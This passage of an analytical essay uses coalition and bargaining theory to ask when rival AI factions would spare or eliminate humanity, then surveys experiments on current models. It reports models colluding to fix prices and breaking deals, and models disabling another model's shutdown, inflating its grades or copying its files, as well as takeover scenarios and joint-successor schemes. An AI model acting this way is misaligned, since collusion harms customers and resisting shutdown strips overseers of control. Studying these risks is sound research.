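Suppose a coalition needs more than 60% of the power present. In the first example, the faction with 46 would have only 51% after people were gone, so it could not eliminate its partner. The weaker faction would have nothing to fear, and the two would remove people. The other examples change as well:

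| People | AI factions | Survivors if a coalition needs over half | Survivors if it needs over 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44, 46 | Everyone | 44 and 46 |
| 1 | 47, 52 | 52 | 47 and 52 |
| 9 | 24, 30, 37 | People, 24 and 30 | 30 and 37 |
| 4 | 24, 32, 40 | 24, 32 and 40 | People, 24 and 40 |

The higher threshold saves people in the last example. The factions with 24 and 40 units could win without them, but the stronger would then have 62.5% and could eliminate its partner. Including people, with their 4 units, reduces its share to just under 59%, which is barely low enough to prevent that. In the other three cases a defensive advantage doesn't help people, although in the second it saves the weaker AI faction.

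### If the factions can bind themselves

All these results assume that no party can commit itself to sparing another. If agreements are binding, the weaker faction in the first example can sign a treaty with the stronger one and remove people without the risk of being removed next. Its share rises from 44% to about 49%, and the stronger faction's from 46% to about 51%.

*Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) relies heavily on the assumption that agreements are binding. In its model, a coalition that has signed an agreement acts as a single player trying to get as much as possible for the group. The members fix their shares when they sign and never renegotiate them. In the first example, people with 10 would therefore face a single opponent with 90. According to the paper, letting members renegotiate would probably change its results about which coalitions form, and a model without binding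 agreements would have to use threats of punishment to explain why members comply.

Binding agreements might also help people if people could make them. If each coalition shared its winnings in proportion to power, the weaker faction would get 49% of everything from a treaty with the stronger faction, but 81% from a treaty with people. The stronger faction could try to outbid people by accepting a smaller share than its power would earn. People could then make a better offer, and the model doesn't predict which side would win the bidding.

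If AI systems could make binding promises to each other but not to people, perhaps by building a joint successor, people would have nothing to offer in a bargain. AI factions would also no longer have the fear of each other that had kept people safe.

An agreement between only some of the factions could be enough to endanger people. In the example with people at 9 and factions at 24, 30 and 37, the two weaker factions have 54 between them. If those two could make a binding agreement, they would no longer need people to keep the peace between them, and could eliminate both people and the strongest faction.

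### Essential and inessential parties

Political scientists have asked a similar question about small states. In *System stability and the balance of power*, Niou, Ordeshook and Rose (1989) look for conditions under which every state can survive with no world government to protect it. They call a system stable when no state could lose its sovereignty. They also define a stricter kind of stability, in which wealth and power shift only because some economies grow faster than others.

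In their theory, a state's survival depends on whether it is essential, meaning that at least one coalition would win with it but not without it. Other states can divide up an inessential state's territory without losing an ally that any of them might need, so it has no guarantee of survival.

If people hold 10 units of power and two AI factions hold 44 and 46, people are essential because either faction can defeat the other with their help but not alone. If people hold 1 and the factions hold 47 and 52, people and the weaker faction are both inessential. If people hold 4 and three factions hold 24, 32 and 40, people are inessential because any two factions can win without them and no single faction can win even with their help. In these three cases, the essential parties are the ones that survive in Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model.

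The theories disagree when people have 9 units of power and the factions have 24, 30 and 37. People are inessential here because adding their 9 never turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Yet in Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model they join the two weaker factions in the ruling coalition, because they would take a smaller share than the strongest faction and can stop their two partners from fighting.

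That result assumes that shares follow power automatically, so the strongest faction cannot save itself by giving up part of what it has. In Niou and colleagues' theory, threatened states can hand over resources, so a strong party can appease its enemies and leave the weak party worse off. People have more reason to expect to survive if they are essential than if they are merely the available partner who would take the smallest share.

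People could also save themselves by handing over resources. Suppose the factions with 44 and 46 threaten people with 10. People can give 4 to the stronger faction, which then has exactly 50 and still can't win alone, because it needs more than half. The other two parties also have 50 between them, so they can't defeat it. Neither will help it destroy the other, because the helper would be next. People survive but lose 40% of their power, and if the strongest faction grew any further, it could defeat both the others.

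*Alliances in Anarchic International Systems* (1994) defines an alliance as a group of countries that protect one another's security but not that of outsiders. It finds that some coalitions strong enough to win a war cannot form alliances, that smaller states can form stable ones, and that only particular countries can act as the balancer between rival sides. Whether people could act as the balancer would depend on how power was divided among the AI factions, not simply on whether people chose the role.

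### What the models leave out

Niou and Ordeshook's *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (1990) finds that a balance of power can protect every state in at least one imaginary world, which it compares to the "frictionless planes" of introductory physics. The real-world complications these models leave out could help people or harm them.

In these examples, each party's power is a single number that everyone knows. The weaker faction protects people in the first example only because it knows it is weaker. If the factions with 44 and 46 each believed it was the stronger, both might agree to remove people first, because each would expect to win the fight that followed. The uncertainty that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend could therefore destroy the protection that people get when one faction fears the other.

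Representing each party's strength as a single number also leaves out what kind of power it has. People might be unable to defeat any AI faction but still control a power station that one faction needs. Adding allies' strengths assumes that they can combine their abilities without difficulty, which may not be true of human soldiers and an AI system that fights mainly through computer networks.

Treating people as one party is also optimistic. If two rival human groups had 4 and 6 instead of a united 10, the AI factions with 44 and 46 would need only one of them. They would eliminate the group with 6 and keep the group with 4, because it would take a smaller share.

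In Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model, the stronger side always wins and loses almost nothing by eliminating the weaker one. But a real war between factions with 46 and 44 would probably be ruinous for both. After removing people, the stronger faction would have about 51% of everything, so it would do better to keep the peace if attacking its partner would destroy more than half of what they both owned. The weaker faction would then have little to fear from helping to remove people. This form of protection therefore becomes weaker as the expected destruction from a war between AI factions increases.

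Each faction in the first example gains about five percentage points by taking people's share. But if people could make each faction lose more than that by removing them, even two factions that trusted each other completely would leave them alone. People may therefore get more safety from being able to impose such losses than from being useful as a balancer.

No party in any of these models values people for their own sake. A faction that did might still be unable to protect them. Suppose people have 4, the factions have 24, 32 and 40, and the faction with 24 wants people to live. The other two factions have 72 between them, so they can eliminate people against its wishes, and all three factions are still stable afterwards. The caring faction could save people only by convincing the others that it would fight on people's side. The faction with 32 would then have to worry that the caring faction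 would die in that fight and leave it alone with the faction with 40.

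## How rival AI systems could settle without people

In several of the examples above, people survive only because the AI factions cannot trust each other to keep a deal. Political scientists who study war have worked out when rivals can reach such deals and what gets in their way.

### Why a deal usually beats a war

War leaves the two sides with less to divide than they had before. James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why they don't agree in advance on a division that both would prefer to fighting.

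In one of his examples, two parties bargain over $100. They can fight instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning all the money. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30, such as $50 each or $35 and $65.

More generally, let the whole prize be worth 1. Party A would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting would cost A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*. The two parties then expect to get:

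- A, from war: *p* − *a*
- B, from war: 1 − *p* − *b*

Both prefer peace if A's share is between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*, which Fearon calls the bargaining range. The range is *a* + *b* wide, so whenever fighting causes any losses, both sides would prefer some peaceful division to war. This assumes that they can divide the prize as finely as they like and that neither enjoys gambling.

The division may still be terrible for the weaker side. If A would win 95% of the time and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, B expects to end up with −0.05 from a war, so it would rather give up everything than fight. Under this model, rivals can avoid a war, but a weak party may still lose what it owns.

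### Two AI systems and people

Suppose there are 100 units of resources. Two equally strong AI systems hold 35 each and people hold 30. Taking people's share would use up 2 units. A war between the AI systems would destroy 40, and the winner would take the remaining 60, including whatever people had left.

| What the AI systems do | Each AI system gets | People get |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the present arrangement | 35 | 30 |
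| Fight each other | 30 on average | 0 |
| Take people's share and split everything | 49 | 0 |

The AI systems have good reason not to fight each other, since war is their worst outcome, but their best outcome is a deal at people's expense. This would still be true if war destroyed 80 units instead of 40. Fighting would then be worth only 10 to each AI system, and the deal would still be worth 49.

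People's safety depends much more on how much the AI systems would use up in taking their share. If taking it used up more than 30 units, the AI systems would be better off leaving people alone.

People could try to prevent a seizure by handing over resources voluntarily. The AI systems would have 98 units between them after a seizure, so people could give them slightly more than 28 and leave both a little better off than if they had used force. People would then keep just under 2 units, about the amount that would have been lost in a seizure. They might not keep even that for long, because giving up most of their resources would probably make them easier to rob.

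The deal could also make peace between the AI systems more secure. While people still hold 30 units, an AI system that attacked its rival and won would get people's share as well. Each system holds 35 units and the winner would end up with 60, so a system would gain by attacking if its chance of winning were above about 58%. After the AI systems have split everything, each holds 49 units and the winner of a war would end up with only 58, so a system would gain by attacking only if its chance of winning were above about 84%.

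These invented figures assume that the AI systems care only about resources. Suppose one of them counted each unit people lost as half a unit lost to itself. The deal would be worth 49 − 15 = 34 to that AI system, less than the 35 it already has, so it would refuse. Its rival would then have to offer it more than half or try to rob people on its own.

### What can prevent a deal

Fearon thinks rational parties go to war for two main reasons. One is that each knows things about its own strength or determination that the other doesn't, and has a motive to exaggerate. If each AI system in the example believed it had a 90% chance of beating the other, each would expect 54 units from a war and refuse a settlement that gave it 49.

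He illustrates this with the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win. The Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved, but it had no good way to use that knowledge in the negotiations. Russia had no reason to believe a boast, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, the explanation would have helped Russia stop the plan.

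AI systems could have the same difficulty. An AI system that revealed an unknown flaw in its rival's software would prove that it could do damage, but the rival could then fix the flaw.

The other main reason for war is a commitment problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than face a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. In the $100 example, suppose whoever strikes first wins 75% of the time. A first strike is then worth $55, so each party needs at least $55 to hold back, and $100 isn't enough to give both that much.

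Fearon also considers prizes that can't be divided, but finds this explanation less convincing. Parties can usually trade one issue against another, pay compensation or draw lots. Mafia families apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to share out construction contracts. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that an indivisible prize creates a commitment problem. Two AI systems might both prefer tossing a coin for the world's only advanced chip factory to fighting a war over it, but the loser could still attack.

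Better information may not prevent war either. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight as it grew surer of Hitler's aims. Days before the war began, the British foreign secretary wrote that he saw no way to accommodate Hitler if Hitler really wanted land in the east. Civil wars can also continue for years after each side has learned how strong the other is. So even AI systems that could measure each other's strength perfectly would need some way to ensure that promises are kept.

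### Reading the other side's program

AI systems might be able to check whether a rival's promise is sincere in ways that people can't. In their online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AI systems could inspect one another's minds, or redesign themselves so that others could easily see they were trustworthy.

A simple game shows how much this could change. Two AI systems have divided people's property, and each must choose between keeping the deal and attacking by surprise. In each cell of the table, the first number is what AI system A gets and the second is what B gets.

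| | B keeps the deal | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the deal** | 49, 49 | 5, 60 |
| **A attacks** | 60, 5 | 29, 29 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A and B each get more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 29, although both would have preferred 49.

Suppose each AI system hands the decision to a computer program, and each program can read the other before it acts. Both AI systems submit the same program: "If the other program is identical to this one, keep the deal. Otherwise, attack." The programs match, so both keep the deal. If A submits anything different, B's program attacks, and A can get no more than 29. Neither AI system gains by changing its program. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named this arrangement a program equilibrium in 2004.

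A deal that requires identical programs is fragile, because an extra space in one program's code would start a war. A more flexible program could keep the deal if it could prove that the other program would keep it too. Two programs could then cooperate even if different engineers had written them differently.

But this works only if the program each side reads is the one that controls the other's weapons. It also fails if either side can replace its program afterwards or keep a second force that the program doesn't control. People could in principle submit a program of their own, but they would have to put software in charge of their defences and judge whether the AI systems were being honest about their programs.

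### Merging goals and building a joint successor

AI systems might also end the conflict between them by merging into one system. Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares them to two companies that want to work together. If the companies trade, they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each keeps secrets. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems, but the people running the larger company may not do what its owners want. Dai suggests that merging might be much more attractive to AI systems than to companies.

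He returned to the idea in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, where AI systems merge by combining their utility functions. A utility function scores each possible outcome by how well it serves an agent's goals.

Suppose two AI systems each score outcomes from 0 to 1, and both score the current world at 0.5. A new project would raise the first system's score to 0.7 and lower the second's to 0.4. Under a treaty, the second system could block the project until it was compensated. If the two had instead merged into one system that maximised the average of their scores, the merged system would go ahead with the project, because the average would rise to 0.55. Both systems might agree to such a merger in advance if they expected projects like this to favour each of them about equally often. The merged system would take people's interests into account only if at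 least one of the original scores had included them.

Dai concludes that AI systems able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so people could not rely on such laws to protect their property. He adds that an AI system that let people shut it down or change it seemingly couldn't merge with one that didn't. The AI systems most likely to side with people might therefore be left out of the strongest alliances.

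In practice, merging would probably mean building a joint successor. The rivals could agree on its goals, then build it somewhere both could watch. They could transfer their resources to it one unit at a time. If one stopped halfway, the other would stop too, and the first would be ahead by only one unit. At the end, both original AI systems would shut down.

The last step, in which both rivals shut down and leave a joint successor in their place, looks hardest. Each would want the other to shut down first, and either might have hidden a copy of itself. But if the merger succeeded, the rivals would no longer have to guard against each other. Powell notes that states may choose war if they expect deterring an attack over the long term to drain more resources than removing the threat would. A joint successor could remove the threat without a war.

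### Whether people could take part

Yudkowsky and Soares think people couldn't join such deals. If AI systems proposed building a new AI that everyone could trust, people would probably lack the skill to design one themselves, or to tell an honest design from one that would cheat them. AI systems would also have little reason to include people who posed almost no threat. They therefore conclude in *Why did you tell a story with only one AI*, another part of the supplement, that it doesn't really matter whether one AI or several carry out a plan to take power from humanity, unless one of the AI systems already cares about people.

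People might not understand a proposed successor, but an AI system on their side could examine it and negotiate for them. They would still have to judge which AI system to trust, using the same limited abilities. However, they could begin testing the system years before any negotiation, while they still owned its computers and could run as many copies as they liked.

The argument also depends on AI systems being able to combine their goals, which nobody can do reliably today. Developers create current AI systems by adjusting billions of numbers in a neural network until its behaviour improves. They don't write down a utility function, and they can't identify which numbers contain the network's goals. Averaging the numbers in two unrelated networks would usually produce a network that didn't work.

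Two AI systems that wanted a joint successor would therefore have to train it to pursue the goals they had agreed on, so they would face the alignment problem that human developers face now. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, points out that an AI system can learn a goal that fits what its designers want during training and then misapply it in new situations. A joint successor that did this might serve neither of its makers. An AI system that couldn't rule this out might prefer to keep its own weapons and sign an ordinary treaty.

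Inspection could fail for similar reasons. An AI system might pass every test and then, without having planned to, behave differently once it was much stronger. A dishonest one might show its rival a sincere copy while a different copy ran its factories. An AI system that allowed inspection might also reveal weaknesses that its rival could attack, much as Japan would have done by explaining its plans.

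AI systems may eventually solve these problems, since they could be much better than people at studying neural networks. But they might become powerful enough to threaten people before they could verify each other's promises. During that period their deals would be as fragile as those between states.

Fast growth would make rival AI systems' promises harder to believe. Suppose two AI systems have just split 98 units evenly. They are equally strong now, so each would expect 29 units from a war, but by next year one of them will be strong enough to have a 90% chance of winning. The weaker system would then expect only about 6 units from fighting, and the stronger one could force it to accept little more than that. The system that will become weaker would therefore do better to fight now for an expected 29 units, unless its rival could bind itself to the even split.

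The AI systems could try to limit each other's growth, but they would have to find every hidden data centre and every secret software improvement.

### Bargaining with people and bargaining with other AI systems

Goldstein uses Fearon's model to ask whether people and AI systems would go to war. He considers only AI systems about as powerful as people, because a far stronger party loses almost nothing by fighting and so has little need to bargain. He concludes, for three reasons, that war is a serious risk. Those reasons suggest that AI systems would often find it easier to make a deal with each other than with people, though he doesn't make this comparison himself.

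First, people and AI systems would probably disagree about who would win a war between them. Test scores don't translate into chances of victory, there has never been such a war, and the two sides might interpret the same evidence differently. Goldstein also expects many people to be overconfident. Someone who thinks an AI system can only ever be a tool may see no need to negotiate with it.

Two AI systems might agree more easily because they could run the same simulations and analyse the results in similar ways. They would still have a motive to bluff and no past wars to learn from. If their designs were very different, they could also have trouble understanding each other. Goldstein suggests building AI systems with a wide range of designs to make it harder for them to act together against people.

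Second, AI systems are likely to gain power quickly. Goldstein expects this to come from more data and computing power, sudden new abilities, and AI systems improving themselves. People who expect to be much weaker in five years have little reason to trust a promise made today. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* makes a related argument that governments might attack early to avoid being left behind.

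If two AI systems both became ten times stronger in the same month, the balance of power between them would stay roughly the same, while people would fall far behind both. The systems' promises to each other could therefore remain believable when their promises to people no longer were. But if only one system advanced suddenly, its promises to the other would also become hard to believe.

Some bargains between an AI system and people would change the balance of power between them. An AI system that agreed to let people install an off switch would become weaker as soon as it kept its promise, and letting it improve itself would weaken people's position. Two AI systems could have the same dispute over which of them may improve, but they could at least accept identical limits.

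Third, people and AI systems might lack focal points, meaning obvious lines that each side expects the other to respect. Goldstein models this as a game. Each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one side limits its fighting, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side therefore prefers to limit the war only if it expects the other to do the same.

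Human armies can spare each other's cities because both sides have cities to lose. AI systems may have no civilians, no homeland and no fear of disease. But two AI systems would both have data centres and backup copies, and could agree not to attack them. They would have less reason to ban nerve gas, which would harm neither of them.

People do have some advantages as negotiating partners. They own the computers AI systems run on, so they can currently examine and test an AI system far more freely than its rivals can. Today's AI systems also learned from human writing, so they may recognise human focal points such as national borders. These advantages would shrink if AI systems took control of their own hardware or developed in ways people couldn't follow.

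### A scenario of competing AI systems

The 2026 scenario from AI Futures Project describes how such bargaining might go. It is a story, so it isn't evidence of how likely any of this is, but it shows which conditions its author thought a deal would need.

The story has three main AI systems. Agent-4 belongs to OpenBrain, the leading American company, and has goals that conflict with people's. Deep-1 belongs to DeepCent, a Chinese company, and is also misaligned. Elara-3 belongs to Elaris Labs, another American company, and is mostly aligned with people.

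Agent-4 and Deep-1 form the first alliance after a copy of Agent-4 arrives at DeepCent. Each would like to cooperate until it can seize power alone, then betray the other. They combine hundreds of thousands of their copies into a single organisation in which each depends on the other. Since neither becomes strong enough to rule alone, they don't have to rely on promises.

The American government then orders OpenBrain to shut down Agent-4, but more than a dozen other countries start using it. Meanwhile, American companies combine their computing power to support Elara-3. Agent-4 and Deep-2, an improved version of Deep-1, estimate that they have only a 10% chance of a successful takeover, and they expect Elara-3 to pull far ahead if they wait.

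After Iranian drones strike an Elaris data centre, Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if the United States keeps advancing its AI. The United States retaliates against Iran but goes no further. Agent-4 and Deep-2 decide that a world war is unlikely to give them their chance, and offer to leave Earth alone if Elara-3 lets them have most of the rest of the universe.

The three AI systems agree to give 50% of space to Deep-2, 25% to Agent-4 and 25% to Elara-3, which will manage its share for the United States and its allies. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government.

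None of them can trust the others to keep this deal as they grow stronger, so they design a joint successor called Consensus-1 to enforce it. Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and making suitable chips takes nearly a year. In the meantime, governments shut down about 90% of the computing power used for AI and cut the fast connections between many of the remaining chips. Inspectors and mass surveillance guard against secret AI development and biological weapons.

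Elara-3 tells the White House everything. Other governments hear only about an arms control treaty, and accept Consensus-1 without knowing that it will also divide up space. China's rulers later lose power and realise too late that Deep-2 had betrayed them. People keep Earth and settle other galaxies, but they permanently lose three quarters of space. Under Bales's definitions, they have mainly suffered some disenfranchisement.

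### What produces this ending

People do fairly well in the scenario because one of the strongest AI systems, Elara-3, is on their side. Without it, the other two could have divided everything between themselves, as the AI systems do in the 49-unit deal. The author says Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the AI Futures Project team. The close race between companies also helps, since it gives people more than one chance to produce an aligned AI system.

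Agent-4 and Deep-2's generous share depends on the parties' attitudes to risk. The two misaligned AI systems would risk destruction for a chance to control whole galaxies, whereas Elara-3 wants to avoid deaths and would accept a smaller share rather than risk losing everything. If Elara-3's side had a 90% chance of winning a war, and we ignore the war's damage, it would accept a guaranteed quarter of space only if that quarter were worth more than 90% as much as the whole. People might well value it that highly, because a quarter of space is far more than they need. But caring about human lives weakens Elara-3's bargaining position.

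Earth survives partly because Agent-4 and Deep-2 care little about it. If they had wanted to start with the nearest metal and energy, they would have had a reason to demand at least part of the planet.

The settlement also requires Consensus-1 to have the goals its makers intended, and the AI systems in the story are never completely sure that it does. The temporary inspections work only because people had invested in the necessary technology beforehand. The author thinks the deal could plausibly collapse instead, leading to an attempted takeover and a world war. He chose the peaceful version largely because it was easier to work out.

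The author took Consensus-1 from the AI systems' deal in *AI 2027*, so the two stories aren't independent support for the idea that rivals would build a joint successor. He tried an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it protected the interests of many nations, but ran into problems with both. He doesn't know whether this reflects something about the world or only his lack of imagination. Kokotajlo, who helped shape the story, finds its course of events a bit too fast and too optimistic. He thinks the United States might have kept racing and won everything, or a third world war might have broken out.

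## How present AI systems treat one another

The last section discussed deals between AI systems far more capable than any that exist. But researchers can already have today's models play games, run shops and grade one another's work to see whether they keep agreements, work together against outsiders or protect each other. The results depend heavily on which models take part and how the researchers set up the experiments.

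### Cooperation in repeated games

Many of these experiments use the prisoner's dilemma, the kind of game the two AI systems in the last section faced when choosing whether to keep a deal or attack. When the same two players meet repeatedly, cooperating can be in each player's interest, because the other can punish a betrayal in the next round.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including several versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In the standard version, two players who cooperate get 3 points each and two who betray get 1 each. If only one betrays, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The players know from the start that the game lasts ten rounds.

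OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and about 37% for people who play a single round. The models differed much less in games that reward coordination or thinking several steps ahead, so the gap probably isn't due to some models misunderstanding the game.

The two extremes aren't fully comparable because the models faced different opponents. GPT-5 Nano was one of 16 mostly cheaper models that played against each other, while Claude Opus 4.6 was one of nine leading models that faced only fixed strategies, such as copying the opponent's last move. A model that reciprocates will look more cooperative against friendlier opponents.

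Each model's response to its opponent's previous move is therefore more informative. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent cooperated, and 4.5% of the time after a betrayal. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated in either case.

The last round shows whether a model will keep cooperating when nobody can punish it for stopping. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth. If both players cooperate for nine rounds and only one defects in the tenth, the defector finishes with 32 points and the other player with 27.

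Two AI factions that had just removed people would be in a similar position, since the stronger could turn on the weaker without fear of punishment. If the stronger faction behaved like Gemini 3 Pro, the weaker one would have good reason to refuse to cooperate in removing people, and that refusal would protect them. The weaker faction would have less to fear from one that behaved like Claude Opus 4.6, so people can rely less on mistrust between AI systems when those systems are more trustworthy towards each other.

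A developer's newer models can also behave very differently from its older ones. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, both small OpenAI models, but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's Flash models.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic make almost 32,000 decisions in seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, reports that Google's models were aggressive in that study and OpenAI's were cooperative. An understanding between two AI factions might therefore not survive an update to either one.

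Zúñiga Bolívar asked whether cooperation would survive competition. Four models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the prisoner's dilemma. In a simulation, 12 players used these strategies, and players with higher scores tended to replace those with lower ones until only one of the three attitudes remained. Zúñiga Bolívar ran the simulation 500 times for each of three ways of prompting each model, making 12 combinations of model and prompting method.

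When aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies started out equally common, cooperative strategies won most often in ten of the 12 combinations and neutral ones in the other two. Aggressive strategies won between 52% and 77% of the runs when eight of the 12 players started out aggressive and a tenth of all moves were accidentally reversed.

The 77% figure is less alarming than it looks, because aggression would have won about 67% of the time if all the strategies had been equally good, since two thirds of the players started with it. Aggression won less often than that in nine of the 12 combinations. But the strategies in each contest all came from one model, so the simulation doesn't show how models from rival developers would treat each other.

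### Fixing prices

Price-fixing is closer than the prisoner's dilemma to what people fear from AI factions, because it involves a third party. Sellers who should be competing for customers instead cooperate at the customers' expense.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied shops run by AI agents that all used DeepSeek-R1, a model from a Chinese developer. The agents set prices over many rounds without being told how customers would respond. Some had instructions to maximise long-run profit, while others considered only present profit. The table compares their prices with the competitive level, at which no seller could earn more in a single round by changing its own price.

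| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal data on past prices | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Adding more sellers eventually helped customers, but going from two sellers to three raised prices.

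A difference in ability did little to stop the collusion. The larger model led in setting a high price, and the smaller one followed. But these sellers could do less harm to each other than the unequal pairs in the coalition model could. A seller that undercuts its partner only takes some of the partner's customers, and the partner can respond by cutting its own price. Evidence that unequal AI systems can run a cartel therefore doesn't show that they could share power after a takeover.

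What the sellers know about each other also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied markets in which sellers offer identical goods and the cheapest seller gets every customer. This should push prices down almost to cost, but language model agents could keep prices well above cost when they read the full history of their rival's prices before setting their own each round.

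Agents that received only summaries of their own profits and revised their plans less often moved towards the competitive price when they played against agents with the same set-up. When agents with different set-ups played each other, one sometimes kept its price high while the other stayed just below it and took the customers, though both could still charge more than cost.

Bichler and colleagues avoid calling this collusion because the word has a particular meaning in competition law. The result for customers is the same whether or not the sellers agreed to it.

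Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found that warning DeepSeek-V3.1 agents in the prompt not to collude lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Charging agents the expected damages for collusion brought prices close to that level. Adding a new seller that behaved at random had the strongest effect. If AI factions responded in the same way, penalizing collusion would work better than asking them not to collude.

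In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), AI sellers colluded on prices more when they could message each other. Oversight could reduce this, but sellers under time pressure sometimes kept colluding. Sellers who colluded more often made less money overall, so buyers could overpay without sellers benefiting.

### Rivals from different developers

In most of the pricing experiments, the competing agents run on the same model or on models from one developer. These models may share flaws and ways of thinking, so their cooperation may be a poor guide to how rival systems would behave.

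The company Andon Labs runs a better test of this, a simulation in which models from different developers manage competing vending machines. Each model tries to end up with as much money as possible. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel with its competitors.

Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a later contest between Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The models ran vending machines for a simulated year and could email each other under pseudonyms. They began coordinating prices once they learned they would compete on the same busy street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the most money on average, at $11,182.

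GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour is a small example of the commitment problem. The three models were willing to make a deal at their customers' expense, but at least one wasn't willing to keep it. If AI factions behaved this way, their bad faith toward one another might give people some protection, but only if their deals broke down before doing permanent harm.

Even models from the same developer differ in how often they collude. Claude Opus 4.8 joined cartels less often than Anthropic's earlier models, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). But in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing when it competed against Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

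Claude Fable 5 also planned to make one competitor a wholesale customer dependent on it for supplies, which would let it dictate that competitor's prices. It was therefore ready both to collude with its rivals and to dominate one of them. Fierce competition among AI systems is not evidence that they won't also work together against a third party.

These contests reward models for making money, so they don't show whether a model would start a cartel if it had some other goal. Unlike human customers, the simulated customers also can't sue, organise a boycott or report the sellers to the police.

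### Preferring AI-written work

AI systems could also disadvantage people without any agreement among themselves, by preferring to deal with each other. Laurito and colleagues tested a form of this in *AI-AI Bias* (2024). They had language models choose between pairs of items based on their descriptions, one written by a person and the other by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. For both consumer products and academic papers, the models mostly chose the item with the AI-written description.

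One possible explanation is that the AI-written descriptions were better, so Laurito and colleagues also measured how often people preferred them. They argue that AI systems making economic decisions could come to discriminate against humans in general, including workers who compete with AI.

AI systems could have this bias without being loyal to each other. Two rival factions could each award most of their contracts to AI-run firms because they liked how the bids read, and human firms would lose business from both. Rivalry between the factions would correct this only if the human firms' bids were so good that ignoring them put a faction at a significant disadvantage.

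GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now old models, and a preference for their writing might not extend to the writing of newer ones. The experiment also concerns choices between texts, and a model that prefers an AI-written advertisement might still treat a human buyer and an AI buyer alike when told which is which.

### Sparing another model from shutdown

In 2026, Potter and colleagues tested whether a model would disobey people to save another model. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes their experiments with seven models from six American and Chinese developers. Each model had to grade another model's work or manage the computer files that contained the other model. If it did the job properly, the other model would be shut down, and nobody asked it to prevent the shutdown.

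All seven models sometimes protected the other model. They raised its marks, disabled the mechanism that would shut it down or copied its files to another server. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly acted openly instead, refusing to complete the task, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the other model deserved an appeal.

Gemini 3 Flash reportedly disabled the other model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when records showed that the two had worked well together. The models also protected partners with poor records, though less strongly. Gemini 3 Pro protected itself more when another model was present, disabling its own shutdown mechanism 31% of the time, compared with 1% when it was alone.

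*Peer-Preservation in LLMs* repeats the main tests on five of these models. The results mostly went in the same direction as the originals but sometimes differed in size. Those for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the original figures, while some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with their own unchanged set-up. So the 99.7% figure isn't a dependable estimate of what the model would do today.

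The replication also replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would be fired after a low score, while keeping the history of the working relationship the same. Across four models, the rates of protecting the human and protecting the AI did not differ significantly.

This result counts against the idea that today's models see other AI systems as being on their side. The models seem to protect colleagues, perhaps especially those who have been helpful. But in a company where AI agents worked mostly with each other, they would have few human colleagues. The same tendency, though it showed no bias towards AI in the experiment, could then lead them to protect AI systems far more often than humans.

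A model's willingness to protect another model also does not show that it would fight for that model. In these tests, the model loses nothing by changing a grade, whereas an AI faction that protected people from a rival might have to risk its own survival.

### A joint attack by similar agents

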